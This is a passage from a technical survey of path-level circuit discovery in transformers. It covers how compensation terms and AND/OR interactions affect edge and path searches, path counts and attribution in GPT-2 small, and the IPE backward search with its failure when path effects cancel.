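Three simple functions of $z = u + v$ show how much a compensation term can contain. In the table, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Function | $u$, $v$ | Full output | Output on $u$ alone | Output on $v$ alone | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
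| $z^2$ | 1, 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$ (AND) | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$ (OR) | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the AND function, each path contributes zero and the compensation term contains the whole output. If an MLP combines information from two heads in this way, neither path through the MLP shows the combination. For the OR function, each path contributes the full output, and the compensation term, which is not on any path, corrects for counting it twice.

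Leaving out the compensation term also changes what it means to remove a path. Without $u$, the first function would output $2^2 = 4$. If we subtract only the term for $u$ and keep the compensation term, the result is 8, because the interaction between $u$ and $v$ is still there. If we recompute the compensation term, we get 4, but then removing one path has changed a term outside that path. An earlier version of the paper, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), assumes that the compensation terms are always present.

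*Skill Path* applies layer normalisation to each head's output when computing that head's MLP term, which rescales the output to a standard size. A head that contributes very little to the residual stream can therefore have as large an MLP term as a head that contributes a lot, and the compensation terms have to correct for the difference. This makes the size of a head's MLP term a poor guide to what the head does in the real model.

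The paper does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the compensation terms account for. It also does not test whether its paths alone reproduce the output, because they are meant to leave out everything unrelated to the skill under study. Path patching, by contrast, never separates an MLP's inputs into different terms, so a path set run this way keeps their interaction wherever the paths continue together.

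### Which edges standard searches miss

An edge subgraph can fully represent an AND or an OR, but a search may miss some of its edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* using three types of gate, each with several earlier components feeding one later component. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and in what they call an ADDER gate each input contributes separately.

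Most automated searches start with a reference run and insert counterfactual values, which is known as noising. Denoising starts with a counterfactual run and inserts reference values. The team compared three kinds of search:

- Greedy search removes one edge at a time and keeps the removal if the output barely changes.
- Gradient methods estimate the effect of every edge at once, with all other edges in place.
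- Mask methods train a number for each edge that says whether to keep it, with a penalty for keeping too many.

They built a one-layer transformer whose MLP computed each gate in turn from two heads, using the AND and OR functions in the table above. The searches found these edges:

| Gate | Noising, greedy or masks | Noising, gradients | Denoising, greedy or masks | Denoising, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
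| AND | both | both | one | none |
| OR | one | none | both | both |
| ADDER | both | both | both | both |

Under noising, greedy search removes the first edge it tests in an OR gate because the second still produces the full output. It then has to keep the second edge, so which edge ends up in the circuit depends on the search order. With mask methods, it depends on the mask's starting values. Gradient methods find neither edge, because the OR function is flat when both inputs are present. Denoising has the same problem with AND gates, since restoring one input doesn't change the output while the other is missing.

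The smallest circuit that reproduces the output therefore needs only one edge from each OR gate. This problem comes from the search objective, so path sets have it too. In the hourglass with the maximum, 3 of the 10 edge subgraphs and 9 of the 16 path sets give the full output of 2. The pair $a \to m \to c$ and $b \to m \to d$ scores perfectly, but so does the pair $a \to m \to d$ and $b \to m \to c$, so the score is no evidence that $c$ relies on $a$ and $d$ relies on $b$.

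The same study proposes running both searches and labeling an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the labeled edges behaved as expected. Removing a second edge from an AND gate added little to the effect of removing the first, removing a single edge from an OR gate had almost no effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function.

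The combined search also gave more stable circuits. With mask training and 1,000 edges, circuits found by noising alone differed between random seeds by about 90 more edges than circuits found by the combined search. Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing the noising circuits, which suggests that the combined circuits left out fewer alternatives. Both kinds reproduced the output about equally well, so a test of faithfulness alone would show little benefit from the combined search.

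If one of the two searches returns far more edges than the other, the rule mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR edges. The three types also do not cover every possibility. Suppose a component outputs 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Changing either input alone changes the output, so both searches find both edges and the rule labels them ADDER edges, even though changing both inputs together has no effect.

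### Two readings of the disagreement

In the hourglass with a product, the path set gives 0 and the edge subgraph gives 2. One explanation is that the subgraph includes combinations outside the hypothesis, which was that $a$ affects the output through $c$ and $b$ affects it through $d$. The edge run also lets $a$ reach $d$ and $b$ reach $c$, so its perfect score is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. The path-set run tests the hypothesis itself, and the result of 0 is grounds for rejecting it.

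The other explanation is that the path set runs $m$ on a mixture of 1 and 0, which $m$ never receives in this network because $a$ always equals $b$. If $x$ can only be 0 or 1, the network gives the same output on every possible input whether $m$ is the product, the average or the maximum. The path set gives 0, 1 and 2 respectively, while the edge subgraph gives 2 each time. The path set's results reflect a real difference between the three versions of $m$, but that difference never affects the network's output.

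The right explanation depends on whether such mixtures occur on ordinary inputs. Suppose $a$ is 1 when a sentence is a question and $b$ is 1 when it is in French. English questions are common, so $m$ regularly receives 1 and 0 together, and its response to them is part of its normal behaviour. If $a$ and $b$ instead carry the same signal, the mixture arises only in the experiment. Researchers can check this by recording the component's inputs across a dataset and comparing them with the inputs to each of its copies in the path-patched run.

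Edge subgraphs can also create unnatural mixtures, but only one per component, while a path set can create a different one for each route from the component to the output.

Choosing a counterfactual input close to the reference input makes the mixtures less extreme. In a number-completion experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that fewer heads seemed to matter when they substituted another number than when they added noise. They suggest less extreme mixtures as one reason, but say nobody can tell which result is more accurate without knowing the true mechanism.

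Making the counterfactual input more similar to the original also shrinks the interactions, but it may hide part of the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.51 when the counterfactual sentence used unrelated names and 0.92 when it swapped the two names in the original. But with swapped names, both sentences contain a repeated name, and all four of the circuit's induction heads dropped out of the top 26.

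## How many paths there are and what they cost to run

To test a set of paths, we have to write the set down and run the model with it. A network with $n$ residual blocks has $2^n$ paths, which is far too many to list in any modern model. Adding up the effects of the paths can still take little compute, however many there are, and the compute needed to run the model with a chosen set depends on how the set is structured.

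### Path length in image networks

Each choice of $k$ of the $n$ blocks gives one path of length $k$, so there are $\binom{n}{k}$ paths of that length. With three blocks, there are 1, 3, 3 and 1 paths of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. Veit and colleagues studied a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks, in which more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from a trained residual network, leaving only the connection that bypasses each one. Deleting a block halves the number of paths, but the error rate hardly changed unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. After ten blocks were deleted, only one path in 1,024 remained, yet the error rate was still only about 20%. In a 15-layer network without bypass connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. They concluded that the paths in a residual network do not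 depend strongly on one another and behave like an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their answers.

Deletion mostly removes long paths, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted block. After ten deletions, the surviving share of paths of length $k$ is $\binom{44}{k}/\binom{54}{k}$, which is 34% for paths through 5 blocks, 1.5% for 17 blocks and 0.04% for 27 blocks. Counting paths also exaggerates the effect of a single deletion. The final output is a sum of 55 terms, and deleting a block removes one term and changes the inputs of later blocks, which the network could tolerate even without redundant paths.

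Veit and colleagues also measured which paths matter for training. Networks learn from gradients, which describe how small changes would affect the error. For each path length, they sampled random paths, sent the gradient back along each path alone, and measured its size at the input. The size fell roughly exponentially with length. They then multiplied the size by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. These paths are 10 to 34 layers deep and make up 0.45% of all paths.

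This breakdown is approximate because adding up sizes ignores that gradients can point in opposite directions and cancel. A retraining experiment by Veit and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks on each batch of images, which centred the path lengths on 11.5 blocks. The resulting network had an error rate of 5.96%, which was not statistically different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, put several functions side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten functions per block had an error rate of 6.42%, close to the 6.37% of a 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. Both results suggest that image classifiers can learn well without long paths, but neither shows which paths a language model uses on a given prompt.

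Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, replaced the comparison with an ensemble by a formula. They multiply each block's update by a number $\lambda$ and expand the output in powers of $\lambda$:

$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\,F_i(z) + \dots$$

There are $n$ terms of first order, $n(n-1)/2$ of second order, and at least $2^n$ in total. They argue that this growth makes the output of a deep network explode, and that this is why deep networks have needed normalisation. If so, shrinking every block's update should work as well. They tested this on small photographs, with the following accuracies in percent:

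| Training method | 10 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, $\lambda = 1$ | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| No normalisation, $\lambda = 1$ | 85.2 | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, $\lambda = 1/n$ | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| No normalisation, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

The terms of this formula match the paths of the treeified graph one to one only if every block is linear. The second-order terms apply the derivative of block $j$, not the block itself, to the output of block $i$. From third order on, some terms are interactions between the outputs of two earlier blocks in a later one, so they belong to no single path.

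The success of $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ also suggests that the number of terms is a poor predictor of the output's size. Suppose each block multiplies a single number by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared output is then $(1+\lambda^2)^n$ times the squared input, a factor that stays below $e \approx 2.7$ at any depth if $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$. If every weight were 1, the output would be $(1+1/\sqrt{n})^n$ times the input, a factor that grows without limit as depth increases. There are $2^n$ paths in both cases, but most of their contributions cancel when the weights have random signs. Dherin and Munn did not test transformers.

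### Counting GPT-2 small

In a transformer, each layer offers more than two routes. A path that reaches an attention layer in GPT-2 small can skip it or enter one of 12 heads through its query, key or value, which gives $1 + 12 \times 3 = 37$ options. It can then enter or skip the MLP. The number of paths is therefore

$$(37 \times 2)^{12} = 74^{12} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{22}.$$

If each head has a single input, there are $13 \times 2 = 26$ options per layer and $26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths. Abdi and Nahavandi count $2^k$ possibilities for a block with $k$ parallel functions because they include every combination of functions. A path can enter at most one head per layer, so each head adds to the number of options instead of multiplying it.

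The number of edges, which we counted earlier, is tiny by comparison.

| Graph | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| Three-block network | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-2 small, one input per head | 11,611 | $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| GPT-2 small, three inputs per head | 32,491 | $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ |

Storing an edge subgraph takes one bit per edge, or about 4 kilobytes, while storing an arbitrary set of paths takes one bit per path, or more than three billion terabytes. In practice, researchers can therefore specify a path set only as a short list or by a rule.

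To find the distribution of path lengths, write a factor $z$ for every component a path enters. Each attention layer contributes $1 + 36z$, since there is one way to skip it and 36 ways to enter a head. Each MLP contributes $1 + z$. Multiplying over all layers gives

$$(1+36z)^{12}(1+z)^{12},$$

and the coefficient of $z^k$ is the number of paths through exactly $k$ components.

| Components on the path | Number of paths | Calculation |
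|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the direct edge from embedding to output |
| 1 | 444 | $12 \times 36 + 12$ |
| 2 | 90,786 | $66 \times 36^2 + (12 \times 36) \times 12 + 66$ |
| 3 | 11,319,484 | $220 \times 36^3 + 66 \times 36^2 \times 12 + (12 \times 36) \times 66 + 220$ |
| 24 | $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ | $36^{12}$ |

In the row for two components, the three terms count paths through two heads, through a head and an MLP, and through two MLPs. The number 66 is $\binom{12}{2}$, the number of ways to choose two of the 12 layers.

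If we pick a path at random, it enters a head in each layer with probability $36/37$ and an MLP with probability $1/2$. Its average length is therefore

$$12 \times \tfrac{36}{37} + 12 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 17.7$$

components, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A typical path goes through a head in almost every layer and through half of the MLPs. Paths through at most two components, the kind a person can easily interpret, make up fewer than one in $10^{17}$.

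These numbers depend only on the shape of the network, so they would be the same for a model with random weights. Every MLP lies on half of the paths and every head on $3/37$ (8.1%), whether or not it affects the task. Removing any one MLP after the first layer removes half of GPT-2 small's paths, but as we saw, the model still does the name-completion task well.

### Adding up paths without listing them

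Listing every path in GPT-2 small would take about 850,000 years at a billion paths per second. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) avoid this by listing only paths that receive enough credit for the output. Their method passes credit backward from the output to the input tokens and stops following any share smaller than 0.001. However, they can compute each token's total credit exactly, without listing paths or using a threshold.

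This is possible because many paths share the same edges. Suppose the three blocks of our example are linear and multiply their inputs by 2, 3 and 0.5. Each path then has a strength, which is the product of the multipliers along it. For example, $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ has strength $2 \times 3 = 6$. The strengths of the eight paths are 1, 2, 3, 6, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3, and they add up to 18. We can get the same total by working through the graph once:

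| Node | Calculation | Sum over all paths to this node |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | – | 1 |
| $f_0$ | $2 \times 1$ | 2 |
| $f_1$ | $3 \times (1 + 2)$ | 9 |
| $f_2$ | $0.5 \times (1 + 2 + 9)$ | 6 |
| $y$ | $1 + 2 + 9 + 6$ | 18 |

In general, let $w_{uv}$ be the weight of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and let $T(v)$ be the sum of the strengths of all paths from the input to $v$. Then

$$T(x) = 1, \qquad T(v) = \sum_{u \to v} w_{uv}\, T(u).$$

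This takes one multiplication and at most one addition per edge, so GPT-2 small needs 32,491 multiplications instead of $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ separate products. If we set every weight to 1, the same calculation counts the paths, giving 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the five nodes.

To get the totals between every pair of nodes, we can put the edge weights in a matrix $A$. The entries of $A^2$ are sums over all two-edge routes, those of $A^3$ over all three-edge routes, and so on. Adding them up gives

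$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

*SCAN* (2026), which uses this formula to find the neurons behind a stored fact, requires the norm of $A$ to be less than 1 so that the series converges. This condition is unnecessary in a graph without cycles, because no route can have more edges than the graph has nodes. The higher powers of $A$ are therefore all zero, and the series ends.

The shortcut does require each edge to have a fixed weight, and no single set of weights describes a component whose inputs interact.

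### Linearised attribution graphs

One solution is to fix the weights for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) first replaces a model's MLPs with features, units that are mostly inactive and easier to interpret than neurons. It then holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens, and error terms that make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. These contributions are the edge weights of an attribution graph.

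A single edge in this graph is a sum over many routes, because a feature can affect a later one through any chain of attention heads between them. In a model with the shape of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the signal can either skip the heads at each layer or go through the value input of one of them. The edge from the embedding to the output would therefore combine $13^{12} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{13}$ routes at a single token position. These routes don't need to be listed, because one backward pass from a feature gives the weights of all the edges into it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The compute needed for the whole graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

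To measure how strongly one node influences another, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edge weights, scale them so that the weights into each node sum to 1, and compute $B$. They use the result to decide which nodes and edges to keep. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same formula to graphs with about a thousand nodes and 100,000 edges.

We can also stop the series early to see how much influence travels along short paths. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 when each feature writes to one layer, and 2.3 when a feature can write to all later layers. In the second graph, one feature can replace a chain of nearly identical features that pass the same signal along. The model is the same in both cases, so path length depends partly on the chosen graph.

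Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute a total score for every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one backward pass. They treat each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant, then multiply each neuron's activation by the gradient that reaches it from the five most likely next tokens. Where the model multiplies two signals $a$ and $b$, they halve the gradient. Otherwise $a$ and $b$ would each be credited with the full product $ab$, the same double counting we saw for AND.

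Both methods gain speed by cutting the routes through queries and keys, so they can show what an attention head moved but not why it attended where it did. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" seemed to have little influence. They suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend. Chen, Plaat and van Stein include queries and keys by giving each of a head's three inputs a third of its credit, an equal split that they chose rather than derived from data.

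Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If $f_0(x) = -x$, the output $x + f_0(x)$ is always zero, but the unsigned graph gives the input full influence over that output.

### What it costs to run a set of paths

When we test a path set, we run the actual nonlinear components, so we cannot multiply edge weights. We also cannot build the full treeified graph of a real model, but many of the copies in that graph compute the same value, and we need to compute each distinct value only once.

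Take a component $v$. Call a route from the input to $v$ a *prefix* and a route from $v$ to the output a *suffix*. Each copy of $v$ in the treeified graph has one suffix $s$. If $P$ is the set of important paths, the copy receives the reference input along the prefixes in

$$R_v(s) = \{\, q : \text{prefix } q \text{ followed by suffix } s \text{ is in } P \,\}$$

and the counterfactual input along all others. Its output therefore depends on $s$ only through this set. Two copies with the same set of important prefixes give the same output, so we need one evaluation of $v$ for each distinct set.

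For the path set $\{p_4, p_7\}$, which contains $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ and $x \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$, the sets are:

| Component | Suffix | Important prefixes | Input to this copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | $f_0 \to y$ | none | $x_c$ |
| $f_0$ | $f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ | $x \to f_0$ | $x_r$ |
| $f_0$ | $f_0 \to f_2 \to y$ | none | $x_c$ |
| $f_0$ | $f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$ | none | $x_c$ |
| $f_1$ | $f_1 \to y$ | $x \to f_0 \to f_1$ | $x_c + f_0(x_r)$ |
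| $f_1$ | $f_1 \to f_2 \to y$ | $x \to f_1$ | $x_r + f_0(x_c)$ |
| $f_2$ | $f_2 \to y$ | $x \to f_1 \to f_2$ | $x_c + f_0(x_c) + f_1(x_r + f_0(x_c))$ |

The treeified graph has seven copies of the blocks, but we need only five evaluations: two of $f_0$, two of $f_1$ and one of $f_2$. An ordinary run of the network takes three. No path set in this network needs more than five. $f_0$ has only one prefix, so there are only two possible sets of prefixes and it needs at most two evaluations. $f_1$ needs at most two because it has two suffixes, and $f_2$ needs at most one because it has one suffix.

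For an edge subgraph, $R_v(s)$ is either empty or contains every prefix made of kept edges, so two values per component are enough. An arbitrary path set can require many more. A head in the second layer of GPT-2 small has 222 prefixes and about $10^{19}$ suffixes. If we chose the paths so that every suffix needed a different set of prefixes, we would have to run that one head about $10^{19}$ times.

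A short list of paths takes a manageable amount of computation, though. All copies with no important prefixes share the value from a single counterfactual run. Any other value of $v$ requires at least one listed path through $v$, so the number of extra evaluations is at most the total length of the listed paths. In *Skill Path*, Chen and colleagues found between 325 and 622 paths for each of the language skills they studied in GPT-2 small. Their graph divides the model differently, but these counts are a rough guide to how many paths a list might contain. On the standard graph, a path has at most 24 components, so 622 paths would need at most $622 \times 24 = 14,928$ extra evaluations. Adding the 156 evaluations of the counterfactual run brings the maximum to the equivalent of about 97 ordinary runs for each pair of inputs.

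The same bound applies if the list contains the *unimportant* paths and a reference run replaces the counterfactual one. Excluding a single path requires at most one extra evaluation for each component on it.

A large path set can be even cheaper than a short list if a simple rule defines it. Suppose we want to test all 91,231 paths through at most two components. For a given component, there are only three cases:

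- If the suffix contains no other component, the prefix may contain at most one.
- If the suffix contains one other component, the prefix must come directly from the embedding.
- If the suffix contains two or more, no prefix is important.

Each component therefore needs at most three evaluations, so the whole test takes no more compute than three ordinary runs. For paths through at most $k$ components, the limit is $k + 1$ runs. Measuring how much of a language model's behaviour short paths alone can reproduce would thus take little compute. No edge subgraph can isolate these paths when $k$ is 2, because splicing two paths with two components each can produce a path with three.

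### When many weak paths drown out a strong one

Even when we can add up all paths, the total may not measure what we want to know. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) compares summing over all routes with taking the single best route as ways to find which words in a prompt affect a model's answer. Its routes run between token positions rather than components. At each layer, a route can stay at its position or move to a later one, and the strength of each step depends on the attention weights, averaged over all heads.

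RIFT treats each step as a wire whose resistance is 1 divided by its strength. The RIFT score for a token is 1 divided by the resistance of the best single route from that token to the answer. This score falls sharply if even one step on the route is weak. The paper compares RIFT with other methods, including attention rollout and attention flow. Attention rollout multiplies the strengths along each route and adds up the products, as we did for $T(v)$. Attention flow calculates how much could flow from the token to the answer through all routes at once.

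To find out which tokens mattered, Jin and colleagues replaced each of 12 tokens per prompt with two different substitutes and measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They tested 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters. The rank correlation between RIFT and the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset. The correlations for rollout, flow and distance from the answer did not exceed 0.37 on any dataset. In the three Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tokens in exactly the order they appeared in 383 of 384 prompts, regardless of the prompts' content.

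The number of routes explains this bias. In a model with $L$ layers, the number of routes to the answer from a token $d$ positions earlier is

$$\binom{d + L - 1}{L - 1}.$$

In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 paths to that position, while a token 100 places before it has roughly $3 \times 10^{27}$. If all steps had equal strength, rollout would score each token in proportion to its number of paths, while RIFT would give every token the same score.

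The same bias appears if we add token positions to the component graph of GPT-2 small. In a prompt with two tokens, a path from the first token to the final output has to move to the second position exactly once, through the key or value of a head. It can move in any of the 12 layers, and in that layer it has 24 options, compared with 37 for a path that stays at its position. The first token therefore has $12 \times 24/37 \approx 7.8$ times as many paths to the final output as the second.

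However, RIFT does not show that long paths matter. For the token that holds the answer, the best route moves between tokens only once in 94% to 100% of prompts, so the method mostly finds one strong attention link. Using the strongest attention weight between a token and the answer position gave correlations only 0.03 to 0.20 lower than RIFT's. Jin and colleagues tested mostly artificial prompts with one-token answers, and they do not prove why a single route predicts so well.

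Attribution graphs provide evidence in the other direction. Ameisen and colleagues removed each active feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on the output with several predictions. Influence summed over all paths predicted the effect better than the direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the measured effect was 0.72.

The two studies are compatible because Ameisen and colleagues did not test the best single path, and Jin and colleagues did not test graphs of features. The type of graph probably matters. Averaging attention over heads produces many weak edges of similar strength, so the total depends mostly on the number of routes. A feature graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, and each edge reflects what its source feature represents, so a few strong paths can make up most of the total instead.

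The combined effect of many paths also depends on their signs. A million paths with a strength of one millionth each add up to 1 if all are positive, but typically to about 0.001 in magnitude if their signs are random. Rollout and the influence matrix $B$ both use only positive weights, so they give the same result in both cases.

A large total can also reflect something other than the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues found that components in GPT-2 small's first layer receive high credit almost as often on similar prompts in which no name repeats as they do on the name-completion task. The components that path patching had identified lost much of their credit on those prompts. Comparing the two sets of prompts separated components specific to the task from those that contribute more generally, which the totals for a single prompt could not do.

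## How paths are searched for automatically

GPT-2 small has about $10^{22}$ paths, so no search can score them all. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) builds paths one component at a time and drops those with little effect. *Skill Path* (Chen and colleagues) first prunes the model to an edge subgraph, then chooses among the remaining paths. Other searches look for important attention heads instead of whole paths. Each of these methods can miss important paths.

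### Scoring one path

IPE stands for Isolating Path Effects. Brunello and colleagues run the model on the reference input and store what each component receives. They then change the signal at the start of a path and pass only the resulting difference from one component to the next. For the path $p_8$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2 \to y$) in the three-block network, the differences are

$$\begin{aligned}
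\Delta_x &= x_c - x_r \\
\Delta_0 &= f_0(x_r + \Delta_x) - a_0 \\
\Delta_1 &= f_1(x_r + a_0 + \Delta_0) - a_1 \\
\Delta_2 &= f_2(x_r + a_0 + a_1 + \Delta_1) - a_2,
\end{aligned}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of $f_i$ on the reference input. The output of the network changes by $\Delta_2$. Each block receives its stored input plus the change from the block before it, and all other signals keep their reference values. The method therefore has to run only the components on the path, not the whole model.

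We can also remove a path by setting $\Delta_x = -x_r$, which is the same as using a counterfactual input of zero.

We can check this numerically on the two-block network with $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(z) = z^2$, $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 0$. Along $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$, the differences are −1, −2 and $(3-2)^2 - 9 = -8$, so the output falls from 12 to 4. Path patching gave the same result when we treated this path as unimportant.

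The two methods always agree on a single path. If we substitute the lines for $p_8$ into one another, the output of $f_2$ becomes

$$f_2\Big(x_r + f_0(x_r) + f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big)\Big),$$

which is the last term of the written-out formula with only the eighth copy of the input changed.

This contradicts what both papers report about earlier work. Brunello and colleagues write that existing path patching changes a set of paths that share certain edges. That is true of the versions with one sender and one receiver, but not of the 2023 definition. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the treeified graph with an example that sends the counterfactual input down exactly one path. Brunello and colleagues acknowledge that this work matches their own idea of a path's contribution, but still group it with methods that evaluate edges. Chen and colleagues go further, writing that path patching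 and treeification can only ablate a particular node or edge, which is wrong for the same reason.

The recursion also predates IPE. *Observable Propagation* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2023) described essentially the same calculation as a way to avoid the computation that treeification requires. Each step takes the stored input of the next component, subtracts the previous component's original output and adds its changed output. IPE's main contribution is to use such scores to search for complete paths and to test the result on a public benchmark.

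### Searching backward from the output

The IPE search starts at the output node and scores every component with an edge to it. It keeps those whose scores reach a threshold, then tries every possible predecessor of each one. The partial paths grow toward the input, and a path is complete when it reaches the embedding.

The search scores a partial path that starts at a component $u$ by replacing the output of $u$ along that route with its counterfactual value, or by removing it. This affects every complete path that ends with the partial path. For instance, scoring $f_1 \to y$ in the three-block network changes both $p_3$ ($x \to f_1 \to y$) and $p_4$ ($x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$).

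Brunello and colleagues use two scores. When they remove a path, they measure the percentage by which the logit of the correct token falls. When they use a counterfactual input, they measure

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(t') - P(t')}{P(t')} + \frac{P(t) - P^*(t)}{P^*(t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is the original answer, $t'$ is the answer to the counterfactual input, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the change. Suppose that changing a path lowers the probability of $t$ from 0.6 to 0.5 and raises that of $t'$ from 0.1 to 0.12. Both terms are then 0.2, so the score is 0.2.

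A search that starts at the input could reuse the differences it has already computed along a path, because they stay the same whichever component comes next. A backward search has to recompute the whole path each time it adds a component, because the new component comes at the start and changes every difference after it.

Incomplete paths are hard to score in a forward search because the change has not yet reached the output and could get there by any route from the last component. Measuring its full effect would require another run of the model for each candidate. Brunello and colleagues tried instead to estimate the effect from gradients, by comparing the change so far with the gradient of the score at the next component's input. The estimates were poor, especially in the early layers, where a forward search starts.

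Brunello and colleagues usually limit a path to as many edges as the model has layers. In GPT-2 small, this allows at most 11 components between the embedding and the output, while the average path has 17.7. The limit rules out nearly all paths, but the search typically stops well before reaching it because the scores fall below the threshold.

Dunefsky and Cohan also search backward, but keep a fixed number of paths instead of using a threshold. They find the $k$ most important one-edge paths into the output, find the $k$ best extensions of each, and keep the best $k$ of the resulting $k^2$ paths. They repeat the last two steps until the paths are long enough. With $m$ nodes and $n$ rounds, the search scores about $nkm$ paths. For five rounds with $k = 10$ on GPT-2 small, which has 157 nodes besides the output, that is 7,850. The amount of computation is therefore predictable, whereas in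 the IPE search it grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Brunello and colleagues report that keeping a fixed number of paths gave similar results in a limited comparison.

Dunefsky and Cohan used path patching to choose paths for further analysis. For each path, they calculated the direction in the residual stream that most affects a chosen difference between logits, holding attention weights fixed and replacing MLPs with linear approximations. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, one path through heads 6.6, 9.1 and 13.11 affects the choice between "she" and "he". The direction for this path was nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.966, where 1 means identical) as the direction for paths that start with heads 6.6 and 9.1 and affect whether the model predicts a stereotypically female or male occupation. This suggests that the model uses the same information about a name for both predictions.

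### Paths hidden by cancellation

The threshold is safe only if a complete path never has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. Brunello and colleagues state this as an assumption. In support, they cite the observation that longer paths tend to have less influence on the output, but some complete paths could still have a larger effect than the partial paths they extend.

The assumption can fail even in a linear network with two blocks. Let $f_0(x) = -0.9x$ and $f_1(z) = 10z$, with $x_r = 1$ and $x_c = 0$. On the reference input, $f_1$ receives $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and outputs 1, and the network outputs 1.1.

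| Route we change | Change in output |
|---|---|
| $x \to y$ | −1 |
| $f_0 \to y$ | +0.9 |
| $f_1 \to y$ | −1 |
| $x \to f_1 \to y$ | −10 |
| $x \to f_0 \to f_1 \to y$ | +9 |

The last two routes are the only completions of $f_1 \to y$. Their effects are 10 and 9 times as large as the partial path's, but they nearly cancel. A search that required a change of at least 2 in either direction would stop after its first step and return nothing. If $f_0(x) = -x$ instead, the partial path has no effect while its completions have effects of −10 and +10, so a search with any threshold above zero would miss them.

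A small circuit may reproduce the output without two paths that cancel each other out, but a researcher who wants to know which paths carry strong signals would miss the two strongest if the search left them out.

Selecting paths by the sign of their score can make the problem worse. In their comparison with the known name-completion circuit, Brunello and colleagues kept only paths that raise the logit of the correct token. This discards any partial path whose total effect is negative, along with any of its completions that have a positive effect. Opposing signals occur in this task because GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the correct name. They left these heads out of the known circuit for this comparison.

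The assumption holds if the effects of the completions all have the same sign and add up to the effect of the partial path. But the search can fail even when no completion has a larger effect than its partial path. In the hourglass with a maximum at $m$, the partial path $m \to c \to y$ has an effect of 1, so the search extends it. As we saw, patching any one complete path has no effect here, so the search returns none of them, although together they carry the entire output.

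### Results on a known circuit and a benchmark

IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes and 47.6% of the edges in Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, using a threshold of $10^{-4}$ for the indirect effect. These percentages do not account for nodes and edges that the search included wrongly, and a lower threshold adds more correct and incorrect ones alike.

Brunello and colleagues attribute the lower figure for edges to the much larger number of possible edges. The definition of an edge may also contribute, because Wang and colleagues let MLPs recompute when they measured "direct" effects between heads. One of their edges may therefore correspond to a route through an MLP in the graph that IPE searches.

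The benchmark is that of Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It uses a difference in logits, $m$, between the correct answer for the reference input and the correct answer for the counterfactual input. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

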